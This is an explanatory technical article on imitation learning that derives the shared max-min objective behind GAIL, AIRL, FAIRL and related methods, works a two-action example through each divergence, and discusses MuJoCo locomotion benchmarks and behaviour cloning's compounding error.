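# Learning reward and policy together in imitation learning: GAIL, f-IRL and IQ-Learn on continuous-control benchmarks

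## Imitation learning, behaviour cloning and the MuJoCo tasks

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded examples of an expert doing it. The usual alternative, reinforcement learning, needs someone to write down a reward, a number that scores each moment of behaviour, and then searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well. Writing that reward is often the hard part. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, point out that an optimiser can exploit a badly chosen reward in ways nobody wanted, and that trial and error on a real machine can be costly or unsafe. Showing the behaviour is sometimes easier. (Imitation deals with the first of these troubles more reliably than the second, since many imitation methods still need a great deal of practice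 in the environment.)

A learner can use demonstrations to copy the expert's actions, or to infer what the expert is trying to achieve and then pursue that. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as the difference between how the expert acts and why. GAIL, f-IRL and IQ-Learn, the main methods compared here, do some of both, because they learn a reward and a policy together from the same demonstrations.

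### A hopping robot as a decision process

Most experiments on these methods use simulated robots. One of the simplest is Hopper, a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot. According to the *Hopper* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, the standard library of such tasks, a controller reads 11 numbers every 0.008 seconds of simulated time: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of three joints, the matching velocities, and the forward speed. It then outputs three numbers between −1 and 1, which are the torques at the joints. The aim is to hop to the right. An episode is one run from a standing start, and it lasts until the robot falls or 1,000 steps (eight simulated seconds) have passed.

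A set-up of this kind is called a Markov decision process. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a rule for the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, a time limit and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For Hopper, the state is the 11 readings, the action is the three torques, and the physics simulator determines the next state.

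A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward r(s, a) is a number for each step, and the return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Training usually weights the reward at step t by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.995, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 61% of one received now. A demonstration is a recorded expert trajectory of states and actions without the rewards, so an imitation learner has the whole decision process except r.

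One more definition does a lot of work later. The occupancy measure ρ of a policy is how often the policy visits each state-action pair, discounted over time and normalised to sum to one:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

In continuous spaces such as Hopper's, ρ is a density and sums over states and actions become integrals. The occupancy measure of a policy that hops quickly has most of its weight on upright, fast-moving states, while that of a clumsy policy has much of its weight on states just before a fall. Summing ρ over actions gives the state marginal, the distribution over states alone. A policy's expected discounted return is the average of r under ρ, divided by 1 − γ, so a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure earns the expert's return whatever the hidden reward is. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which introduced GAIL,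 uses a version without the factor 1 − γ and relies on an older result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure is the expert's policy.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. It picks the policy that maximises the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs, without ever running the robot. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2021) credits it with a fixed objective over data that do not shift during training, an advantage that no other method here has.

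The weakness of behaviour cloning appears when the cloned policy takes control. Suppose it applies slightly too little torque on one landing, and the torso tips a little further forward than in any demonstration. No recorded pair shows how to recover from that tilt, because the expert never needed to. The network extrapolates, probably badly, and the next landing is worse. Each error takes the policy further from the demonstrated states, and its errors grow as it moves away from them. Hopper tolerates little of this drift, because the episode ends once the torso tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Researchers call the mismatch between training states and visited states covariate shift, and the resulting accumulation of errors compounding error. Theorists have bounded how fast compounding error grows with episode length.

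Ho and Ermon's 2016 results on Hopper show how poorly behaviour cloning can perform when demonstrations are scarce. Their expert averaged a return of 3,571 and a random policy 14. Behaviour cloning reached 51 from 4 demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each, 1,026 from 11, 1,949 from 18 and 3,384 from 25. On the usual normalised scale, where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1, its score rose from 0.01 to 0.95 as demonstrations were added. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's later results fit the same pattern. On a version of Hopper in another simulator, PyBullet, they cloned from a data set of a million steps thinned to every twentieth, and got a return of 1,006, compared with an average of 1,078 for the demonstrations themselves. The failure is therefore specific to scarce data, so interpreting a benchmark table requires knowing how much the benchmark's designers limited the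 data.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

The other classical approach, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or likely, then learns a policy from that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published four years later, Abbeel and Ng made it more tractable by assuming that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights.

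Hopper's true reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights of 1 on forward speed, 1 on whether the robot is still up, and −0.001 on the sum of the squared torques. A classic algorithm would guess the weights and train an optimal policy for them. It would then raise the weight of any feature whose total is lower along the policy's trajectories than in the demonstrations, lower the weight of any whose total is higher, and repeat with the new weights. When the totals agree, the policy earns the expert's return under the true weights, even if the algorithm has not found those weights.

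The second step takes the most computation, because every small revision of the reward requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem in an inner loop. Ho and Ermon's method, which avoids the inner loop, used 500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs on Hopper, or 25 million in all. They report that training their experts on the true reward took a comparable amount. A classic algorithm would need roughly that many for each revision of the reward weights, less whatever it saved by starting from the previous policy. GAIL and its relatives cut the inner loop short by improving the policy a little, revising the reward a little, and repeating, without finishing either before updating the other. The next section gives the objective that this alternation is meant to solve.

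A second difficulty, which more computing can't remove, is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank give the extreme case, in which the reward is zero everywhere and every policy, including the expert's, is optimal. Gleave and Toyer distinguish ambiguity that is harmless from ambiguity that isn't. Doubling a reward never changes which policy is best, and neither does potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering certain states and takes it back on leaving them. But two rewards can also agree wherever the expert went and disagree elsewhere, so demonstrations from a hopper that never falls, for example, contain no evidence about what it should do on the ground.

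Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning narrows the set of rewards that could explain the demonstrations. The best policy now maximises return plus α times the entropy of its action choice at every step, where α sets the weight of entropy relative to return. The soft Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected future return plus weighted entropy after taking action a in state s. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), so if one setting of the torques beats another by exactly α in soft Q-value, the policy picks it about 2.7 times as often. Under this model an expert's lapses are less likely choices, which Gleave and Toyer consider important for modelling people. The zero reward also no longer explains every demonstration, because its best policy is now to act uniformly at random, which real demonstrators do not do.

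Even so, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations from a single fixed decision process narrow the reward only to a family of candidates specific to that process, though recent theory shows that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can determine it. For Hopper, that might mean demonstrations from experts with a light torso and a heavy one. The standard benchmarks provide only one body per task, so a method can imitate perfectly on them and still learn a reward that would produce the wrong behaviour in a different robot.

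Every method that learns a reward also needs an algorithm to improve the policy against it, usually one of three. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how far each update can move the policy's action probabilities, so that one noisy estimate cannot ruin the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approximates the same limit more simply. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns a soft Q-function from stored experience and fits the policy to it. Because SAC reuses old steps, it generally needs fewer new ones. The choice of algorithm can decide the result of a comparison. In Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's 2021 tests on a two-legged walker, PPO with access to the true reward reached a return of only 536, against 1,107 for the demonstrations, so the imitation methods that used PPO had little chance of matching the expert.

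### The five MuJoCo tasks

MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and tasks built on it have been the common test for this family of methods since GAIL. Five locomotion tasks recur. The figures below are for version 5 of these tasks, the current version.

| Task | Body | Numbers observed | Torques | The episode ends early if | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, 2D | 11 | 3 | the torso drops to 0.7 m or tilts by 0.2 radians | 1 for staying up, plus forward speed, minus a torque cost |
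| HalfCheetah | two legs and a long trunk, 2D | 17 | 6 | never | forward speed minus a torque cost |
| Walker2d | two legs, 2D | 17 | 6 | the torso leaves the range 0.8–2.0 m or tilts past 1 radian | as for Hopper |
| Ant | four legs, 3D | 105 | 8 | the torso leaves the range 0.2–1.0 m | as for Hopper, minus a cost for hard contacts |
| Humanoid | legs and arms, 3D | 348 | 17 | the torso leaves the range 1.0–2.0 m | 5 for staying up, plus 1.25 times forward speed, minus torque and contact costs |

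In every task the learner observes its speed but, by default, not how far it has travelled. The hidden reward depends mainly on speed, so a method trying to learn that reward can get its main component almost directly from the state. Tasks in general can't be expected to make this so easy.

Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page lists a reward of 5 points for each step the humanoid stays upright. A humanoid that only stands for a full episode therefore collects about 5,000 points, more than half of the 9,575 that Ho and Ermon's expert averaged in 2016. A high score on such a task partly reflects not falling over. HalfCheetah is the exception. According to Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, no posture ends the episode, so a cheetah on its back keeps moving and generating data for all 1,000 steps.

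Raw returns from different papers are hard to compare because the tasks have changed while keeping the same names. In Ho and Ermon's Ant, each observation had 111 numbers. Version 4 left out the contact forces by default, which leaves 27, and version 5 restored most of those forces, according to the change log in Farama Foundation's *Ant*. For three versions, Walker2d's left foot had a friction of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9. The maintainers then made them equal, and Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* notes that the right foot now slides less and takes more force to move.

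In *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the Farama Foundation, which maintains the suite, dates the robot models to around 2012, calls them unrealistic compared with actual robots, and says that current reinforcement learning algorithms, including SAC, can solve even the hardest tasks. It is partly an advantage for imitation research that the tasks can be solved. If a strong algorithm can solve Humanoid from the true reward, then when an imitation method using the same algorithm fails, the fault is probably in its learned reward or its data.

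The "expert" in these studies is usually a trained policy. Ho and Ermon trained theirs with TRPO on the true reward, and Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank took their demonstrations from a SAC agent partway through its training. Unlike a human demonstrator, such an expert receives exactly the same observations as the learner and is trained on an explicit reward, so researchers can hide that reward while the learner trains and use it afterwards to score the learner.

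### Four views on how to imitate

The literature contains four positions on how best to use demonstrations. GAIL is based on the view that people want the policy, so it trains the policy against a classifier that distinguishes its state-action pairs from the expert's, and the classifier can be discarded afterwards. f-IRL and maximum-likelihood IRL are meant to recover a stationary reward, one that stays fixed after imitation ends and can train a new policy from scratch. IQ-Learn learns a single soft Q-function that determines both a policy and a reward, which avoids adversarial training. Some researchers would try plain behaviour cloning first, arguing that it is stable, takes little compute and is often good enough when demonstrations are not artificially scarce.

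## The max-min objective the methods share

Alternating between policy updates and reward updates makes sense only if both work on the same problem. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, write that problem as

max over r, min over π:  L(π, r) = E_E[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

Here E_E[r] and E_π[r] are the average rewards per step under the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner, so the first two terms measure how much more reward the expert gets than the learner. H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(a|s) over the state-action pairs it visits. The reward regulariser ψ(r) is a convex penalty that the method's designer chooses.

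The reward update raises L by making rewards high where the expert goes and low where the learner goes, as far as ψ allows. The policy update lowers L by moving towards high reward while keeping the choice of actions random. Entropy has a minus sign because the policy minimises L. Since the expert's term does not depend on π, the policy update for a fixed reward is ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with the entropy weight α set to 1.

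A problem with one state and two actions, A and B, can be worked by hand. The expert picks A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1, and an untrained learner picks each with probability 0.5. With only one state, these probabilities are also the occupancy measures. If the reward is 1 for A and −1 for B, the expert's average reward is 0.8 and the learner's is 0. The best policy for that reward picks A with probability e/(e + e⁻¹), about 0.88, which reduces the gap between expert and learner from 0.8 to about 0.04.

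Ho and Ermon state the objective in terms of costs, which the learner tries to minimize, and substituting r = −c gives the version above. Their classifier outputs the probability that a pair came from the learner, whereas D below is always the probability that it came from the expert. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the max-min form as the basis of both maximum causal entropy IRL (2010) and GAIL.

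### Apprenticeship learning: the game with linear rewards

Abbeel and Ng had already used this max-min objective in 2004, with rewards that were weighted sums of k known features and a weight vector of length at most 1. Each round of their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then trains an optimal policy for those weights. Once that margin falls below ε, some mixture of the policies comes within ε of the expert's feature totals, and therefore within ε of the expert's return. The number of rounds needed grows roughly as k log k and does not depend on the number of states.

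Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* explicitly treats the max-min objective as a two-player zero-sum game. The apprentice chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the reward weights under which the apprentice does worst relative to the expert. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has the same value whichever player chooses first. The paper solves it with an algorithm for very large games that needs about log k rounds, where k is the number of reward features.

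Their version also requires the weights to be non-negative, so the designer has to know in advance whether more of each feature is good or bad. That knowledge lets a learner surpass a poor expert. For example, a hopper that moves faster than the demonstrator and uses less torque scores higher under every allowed reward. Abbeel and Ng's learner would instead match the demonstrator's feature totals, even where the demonstrator performs poorly.

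If the true reward lies outside a linear class, a policy that does well on every reward in the class may still do badly on the true one. In Ho and Ermon's 2016 tests with 4 demonstrations, feature matching equalled the expert on Hopper (3,572 against 3,571) but scored −2,053 on Ant, where a random policy scored −70. Ho and Ermon instead let r be any function of state and action and control it through ψ.

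### Why learning a reward amounts to matching occupancy

Suppose we solve the max-min problem for a reward, then run reinforcement learning on that reward. Ho and Ermon found that we can characterize the resulting policy mathematically without running either procedure.

Their argument starts from the one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures, which Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved. Non-negative numbers ρ(s, a) form some policy's occupancy measure exactly when they satisfy, for every state s,

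Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states. In words, the time spent in a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow in from other states. Dividing gives back the policy: π(a|s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′). (The division fails for a state the policy never visits, so the correspondence says nothing about behaviour there.)

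Changing variables from the policy to ρ makes the minimisation convex. If a hopper has to choose correctly at two successive landings, with probability p each time, its chance of success is p², and longer tasks involve higher powers of p. The return is therefore a complicated function of the policy, and minimising over policies directly is not a convex problem. But as a function of ρ, the expected reward is a weighted sum. The entropy is strictly concave in ρ, so L is strictly convex in ρ, and L is concave in r because ψ is convex. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the same change of variables to make a matching problem convex in the offline setting, where the learner has only recorded data.

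The valid occupancy measures form a closed, bounded, convex set, so a minimax theorem applies and the max and min can be swapped without changing the value. The objective therefore has a saddle point, a reward and policy that neither update can improve on its own. Inverse reinforcement learning returns the saddle point's reward. Strict convexity means that only one occupancy measure is optimal for that reward, so reinforcement learning on it returns the saddle point's policy.

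With the order swapped, the reward update comes first, against a fixed policy. The most it can achieve is

ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) = max over r of { E_E[r] − E_π[r] − ψ(r) }

which mathematicians call the convex conjugate of ψ. The policy that comes out of the two procedures is therefore the one that minimises ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π). In Ho and Ermon's costs, the argument is ρ_π − ρ_E instead.

This proof relies on the entropy term. Without it, and with a constant ψ, the zero reward would again be a solution, and the second procedure could return any policy.

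The choice of ψ therefore determines how the distance between learner and expert is measured, and anyone who only wants the policy can minimise that distance directly. GAIL does this with its classifier, while IQ-Learn solves the same problem through its soft Q-function. But the proof assumes finite states and actions and exact optimisation over all functions. The objective is convex in ρ but not in the weights of a neural network, so training may not reach the saddle point even though one exists.

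### What happens without a penalty

A constant ψ does not restrain the reward update. If the learner visits a state-action pair even slightly less often than the expert, raising the reward there can make the gap between their expected returns arbitrarily large. The conjugate is therefore infinite unless the two occupancy measures agree everywhere, so the only solution is an exact match.

In this case the rewards are Lagrange multipliers, each enforcing the equality constraint for one state-action pair. In the two-action example, the reward for A must exceed the reward for B by log 9, about 2.2, because that difference gives a maximum-entropy policy that chooses A with probability exactly 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Ho and Ermon interpret the reward revisions of the classic algorithms as adjustments to these multipliers.

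Matching the expert's recorded state-action frequencies exactly is the wrong objective when there are only a handful of demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's smallest Hopper data set has only about 200 state-action pairs from a continuous space. Every other pair has an observed frequency of zero, so an exact match would forbid the learner from visiting it just because the recording was short. There may also be no policy that matches the recorded frequencies. Finally, an exact match imposes one constraint for each point in the space, which is too many to handle with a neural network policy.

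A better choice of ψ relaxes this requirement, but the method still relies on the data to estimate how often the expert visits each state. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a small problem in which the expert demonstrates the right action once in every state. Behaviour cloning recovers the expert's policy, but GAIL's objective can miss it because the state frequencies in the data differ from those the expert's own behaviour would produce. MuJoCo demonstrations normally come from whole expert episodes, so the standard benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this weakness.

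### Choosing ψ

The table gives the main choices and the value of each distance for the two-action example, leaving out the entropy term.

| What ψ does to the reward | Distance minimised | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ψ constant) | Zero for an exact match, otherwise infinite | Infinite |
| Allows only weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1 | Straight-line distance between average features | 0.57 |
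| Allows only weighted sums with non-negative weights that add up to 1 | Learner's largest shortfall on any one feature | 0.4 |
| Keeps the reward between −R and R | 2R times total variation | 0.8 for R = 1 |
| Limits how steeply the reward changes, to K per unit of distance | K times Wasserstein-1 | 0.4 for K = 1 |
| Charges αr², averaged over expert data | Chi-squared divided by 4α | 0.44 for α = 1 |
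| Charges GAIL's penalty | Jensen-Shannon minus log 4 | 0.203 minus 1.386 |

The two feature rows use the reward classes of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire, with one indicator feature per action in this example. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here 0.4. Wasserstein-1 is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance moved, and A and B are one unit apart. Chi-squared is the sum of the squared differences in probability, each divided by the expert's probability, here 1.78. Garg and colleagues give the correspondences for bounded, smooth and squared-penalty rewards.

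In terms of rewards, GAIL's penalty is the average over expert data of r − log(1 − e⁻ʳ), and it allows only positive rewards. Writing D for 1 − e⁻ʳ turns the reward update into maximising

E_E[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)]

which is the standard objective for a classifier that separates expert pairs from learner pairs. Its best possible value is the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus the constant log 4.

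The Jensen-Shannon divergence is built from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q). The order of the arguments matters. In the example, KL(expert, learner) is about 0.368 and KL(learner, expert) is about 0.511. Jensen-Shannon adds KL(expert, average) and KL(learner, average), where the average of the two distributions is 0.7 and 0.3. This gives 0.116 + 0.087 = 0.203. Some papers, including *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020), halve the sum, which would give 0.102.

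KL, Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared are all f-divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are by averaging a convex function f of their ratio. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows how to construct a ψ that produces any chosen f-divergence.

The penalty ψ also determines what kind of reward is learned. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2025), the best reward for a fixed policy is the one at which the gradient of ψ equals ρ_E − ρ_π. If ψ is strongly convex, meaning curved by at least some fixed positive amount everywhere, small errors in the policy's occupancy cause only proportionally small errors in the reward. But under a squared penalty, the best reward against a learner that matches the expert exactly is zero everywhere, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the reward.

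Entropy prevents that in practice, but it also keeps the learner from fully matching the expert. With rewards between −1 and 1, A can be worth at most 2 more than B, so the learner in the example settles at 0.88 on A, short of the expert's 0.9. With the squared penalty and α = 1, it settles at about 0.73, and the reward still favours A by about 0.97. Weakening the penalty or reducing the weight on entropy brings the learner closer to the expert. Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight to zero on all their tasks except Reacher, a simple arm, so GAIL's original locomotion results come from the objective without its entropy term.

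*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes precise a statistical benefit of regularisation. Its algorithm penalises the squared reward, averaged over a mixture of expert and learner data. The version in the table averages over expert data alone, so it doesn't penalise rewards where the expert never goes, and they can fall without limit. Adding learner data fixes this. The algorithm also penalises the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, which reduces to the usual entropy term when the reference is uniform.

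With N demonstrations and K practice episodes, the distance from the saddle point of the regularised game, for fixed penalties, provably shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. Halving this error takes about twice as much data, rather than the four times required at the usual square-root rates. But the saddle point can itself be some way from the expert, as the two-action example shows, so the theorem does not guarantee equally fast progress towards the expert's return.

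### Where behaviour cloning fits

Behaviour cloning has no reward and no opponent, but the same distances describe it. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the mismatch between expert and learner into two parts:

KL(ρ_E(s, a), ρ_π(s, a)) = KL(ρ_E(s), ρ_π(s)) + E_E[KL(π_E(·|s), π(·|s))]

The first part compares the states they visit, and the second compares their choices of action, averaged over the expert's states. Cloning maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions, which minimises only the second part. The two-action example has one state, so the first part is zero and cloning minimises the whole 0.368. On Hopper, compounding error increases the first part, because a clone that falls early hardly visits the fast, upright states where the expert spends its time.

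The two parts are linked. A clone that copies the expert's choices perfectly in every state the expert visits also visits the same states, so, as Ghasemipour and colleagues note, cloning and adversarial methods have the same ideal solution. For an imperfect clone, the first part is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the second. At γ = 0.995 that factor is 199, so a modest action error allows a very large state error but doesn't guarantee one.

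*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) classes behavioural cloning as KL minimisation and GAIL as Jensen-Shannon minimisation. For cloning, this holds if the divergence compares whole trajectories instead of occupancy measures. The expert and learner share the same starting-state distribution and dynamics, so these factors cancel from the ratio of trajectory probabilities, leaving only the action probabilities, which cloning trains the policy to match. However, a policy can do fairly well on this divergence and still spend its time in states the expert rarely visits.

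In 2019, Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether the missing state term explains why adversarial methods outperform cloning when demonstrations are few. Cloning differs from those methods both in ignoring state frequencies and in using KL in the direction from expert to learner. To separate the two effects, they built an adversarial method that keeps cloning's direction of KL but applies it to states and actions together. They concluded from simulated control tasks that matching the expert's states contributed most to the advantage. Later theoretical work limits how far this conclusion extends. Zhou and colleagues point out that, because offline cloning can succeed, a learner does not always have to practise in the environment.

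## GAIL trains a policy against a classifier

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) produces a reward, but controlling a robot still requires training a policy on that reward. Ho and Ermon built their 2016 case for GAIL on this point. They noted that researchers often judged IRL algorithms by how well the resulting policy behaved, and questioned the need to learn the reward separately. GAIL matches the expert's occupancy measure directly. It still uses something that works as a reward, but that reward changes every round and only has to help the current policy improve.

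*LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for whole-body control, still includes GAIL among its standard algorithms. It recommends GAIL when demonstrations exist, nobody has written a task reward, and the learner does not have to track the recorded motion frame by frame.

### One round of training

GAIL takes its structure from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, one network generates samples, such as images, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator misclassifies. In GAIL, the policy is the generator and its samples are state-action pairs. GAIL treats the simulator as a black box, so it must train the policy with reinforcement learning.

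Ho and Ermon gave the policy and the discriminator the same architecture, two hidden layers of 100 units, and started both from random weights. Each round then has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator D to increase E_E[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)], using the demonstrations for the first average and the new trajectories for the second.
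3. Give every new pair the reward −log(1 − D), and take one TRPO step on the policy to increase its return.

Only step 2 uses the demonstrations, so the policy never trains directly on the expert's actions. Unlike behaviour cloning, step 3 credits each action with the discounted rewards that follow it as well as its own. If a slightly weak push on one landing leads to a stumble ten steps later, the low rewards during the stumble count against the push.

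*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats step 3 as a general function that takes a policy and a reward and returns a better policy. This is fair because other algorithms can replace TRPO, as PPO does in *LocoMuJoCo*.

### The ideal discriminator

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator has a simple formula. Each state-action pair contributes ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) to the objective in step 2. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 − D), and therefore

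D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

In the earlier problem with one state and two actions, the expert picks A with probability 0.9 and the untrained learner picks it with probability 0.5. The ideal D is 0.9/1.4 = 0.643 for A and 0.1/0.6 = 0.167 for B. A state-action pair that the expert and learner visit equally often would get 0.5.

Substituting this D back into the objective gives

E_E[log(ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π))] + E_π[log(ρ_π/(ρ_E + ρ_π))]

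The sum ρ_E + ρ_π is twice the average of the two distributions, so each term is a KL divergence to that average, minus log 2. The two terms add up to the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus log 4. With D held fixed, the policy affects only the second term, and maximising the reward −log(1 − D) lowers that term. A small policy step that increases this reward therefore reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

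The step has to be small because the reward is computed for the current policy and changes when the policy does. In the example, A earns 1.030 and B earns 0.182. If the learner moves to picking A with probability 0.6, the ideal discriminator changes and the difference between the rewards falls from 0.847 to 0.693. At 0.9, both actions earn the same reward, so there is no incentive to change the policy. But a learner that fully maximized the first reward would pick A every time. Only the expert would then pick B, so the ideal D for B would be 1 and its reward would be infinite.

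Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, identify this as a general weakness of adversarial methods, which are guaranteed in theory to converge only when policy updates are small. They propose using the log of the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π as the reward and adding a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. With an ideal discriminator, this guarantees improvement even for large updates. In the example, the best response multiplies the learner's old probabilities by the ratios 1.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.9 and 0.1 in one step.

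### Turning the discriminator's output into a reward

Step 3 can use other functions of D. Most are easiest to compare through the logit h = log D − log(1 − D), which equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π) for an ideal discriminator. This log ratio is positive where the expert goes more often than the learner and negative where the learner goes more often.

| Reward | Common name | Action A | Action B | Divergence |
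|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | GAIL | 1.030 | 0.182 | Jensen-Shannon |
| log D | a GAIL variant | −0.442 | −1.792 | reverse KL minus Jensen-Shannon |
| log D − log(1 − D) | AIRL | 0.588 | −1.609 | reverse KL, KL(learner, expert) |
| −h · eʰ | FAIRL | −1.058 | 0.322 | forward KL, KL(expert, learner) |

In 2018, Fu, Luo and Levine published adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which also aims to recover a transferable reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues introduced FAIRL, the forward-KL counterpart of AIRL.

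These correspondences assume that all episodes have the same length. The policy maximises the sum of rewards over an episode, while a divergence is an average over the occupancy measure. If every episode lasts T steps, the sum is T times the average, so maximising one maximises the other. If the policy can change T, it can raise its return by prolonging episodes when rewards are positive or ending them early when rewards are negative, and this survival bias can be mistaken for imitation.

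GAN practitioners adopted the log D form because the original objective gives the generator almost no gradient when the discriminator classifies its samples as fake with high confidence. The same problem can arise in imitation. Suppose the discriminator gives two of the learner's pairs logits of −10 and −5, correctly classifying both with high confidence. GAIL's rewards for them are about 0.00005 and 0.007, so the policy learns little about which is better, whereas the log D rewards are about −10 and −5.

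*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) showed that the log D step minimises reverse KL minus twice the halved version of Jensen-Shannon, which is the table's entry. This difference simplifies to twice the KL divergence from the average of the learner and expert distributions to the expert distribution. It is zero only when the learner matches the expert, so subtracting a divergence does not make the learner better off by being different.

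GAIL's own reward mostly encourages the learner to visit pairs it has neglected, because it rises steadily for positive h and flattens towards zero for negative h. The log D form mostly discourages pairs that the learner overuses. AIRL's reward is a straight line in h and does both. (Ghasemipour and colleagues plot log D under the name GAIL, so their account of what "GAIL" discourages applies to the variant.)

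Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues found in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) that AIRL's reward did best with demonstrations from trained policies and GAIL's with demonstrations from people. All these objectives have the same ideal solution, so the divergence does not explain this result. The choice among them affects how the learner approaches that solution and which errors remain when it cannot match the expert exactly.

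### f-MAX, FAIRL and the two directions of KL

Forward KL, KL(expert, learner), averages log(ρ_E/ρ_π) over the expert's data, so it heavily penalises a learner that neglects something the expert does. Reverse KL averages log(ρ_π/ρ_E) over the learner's data, so it penalises a learner that does things the expert doesn't. If the learner in the example always picks A, its reverse KL is only 0.105 because the expert often picks A too, but its forward KL is infinite because it never picks B.

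The difference between forward and reverse KL matters when the expert has several ways of doing a task. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, and the learner's policy can produce only one broad spread of paths. Forward KL favours a spread that covers both sides and the obstacle between them, while reverse KL favours choosing a side. In grid-world experiments, Ke and colleagues found in 2019 that policies trained with reverse KL settled safely on a subset of the expert's options, whereas those trained with forward KL or Jensen-Shannon often behaved unsafely. Ghasemipour and colleagues could neither confirm nor reject an advantage for reverse KL on MuJoCo, and noted that a proper test would need experts with more than one mode of behaviour.

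f-MAX, from the same 2019 paper by Ghasemipour and colleagues, extends the adversarial recipe to other f-divergences. It relies on a formula from GAN research:

D_f(ρ_E, ρ_π) = max over T of { E_E[T] − E_π[f*(T)] }

Here T is any function of state and action, and f* is the convex conjugate of f. A network that computes T replaces the discriminator, and the policy receives f*(T) as its reward. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives reverse KL, and with the best T the reward is log(ρ_E/ρ_π) − 1. This is AIRL's reward apart from the constant, so the paper could identify AIRL as a reverse-KL method.

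Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that f-MAX fails for forward KL, where f(u) = u log u and the policy's reward becomes the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π. This ratio averages 1 under the learner for every policy (in the example, half of 1.8 plus half of 0.2), so they conclude that it gives no training signal. They designed FAIRL's reward so that its average under the learner is exactly the negative of the forward KL (−0.368 in the example).

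This argument has a gap because a policy step holds the reward fixed and increases the probability of actions that score above average. FAIRL's reward has the right average but favours B, so with an ideal discriminator, a small step on it would move the learner in the example away from the expert. With the ratio as the reward, A scores 1.8 and B scores 0.2, which correctly favours A. *New Losses for Generative Adversarial Learning* (2018) derives the same ratio, written as D/(1 − D), from the true gradient of forward KL.

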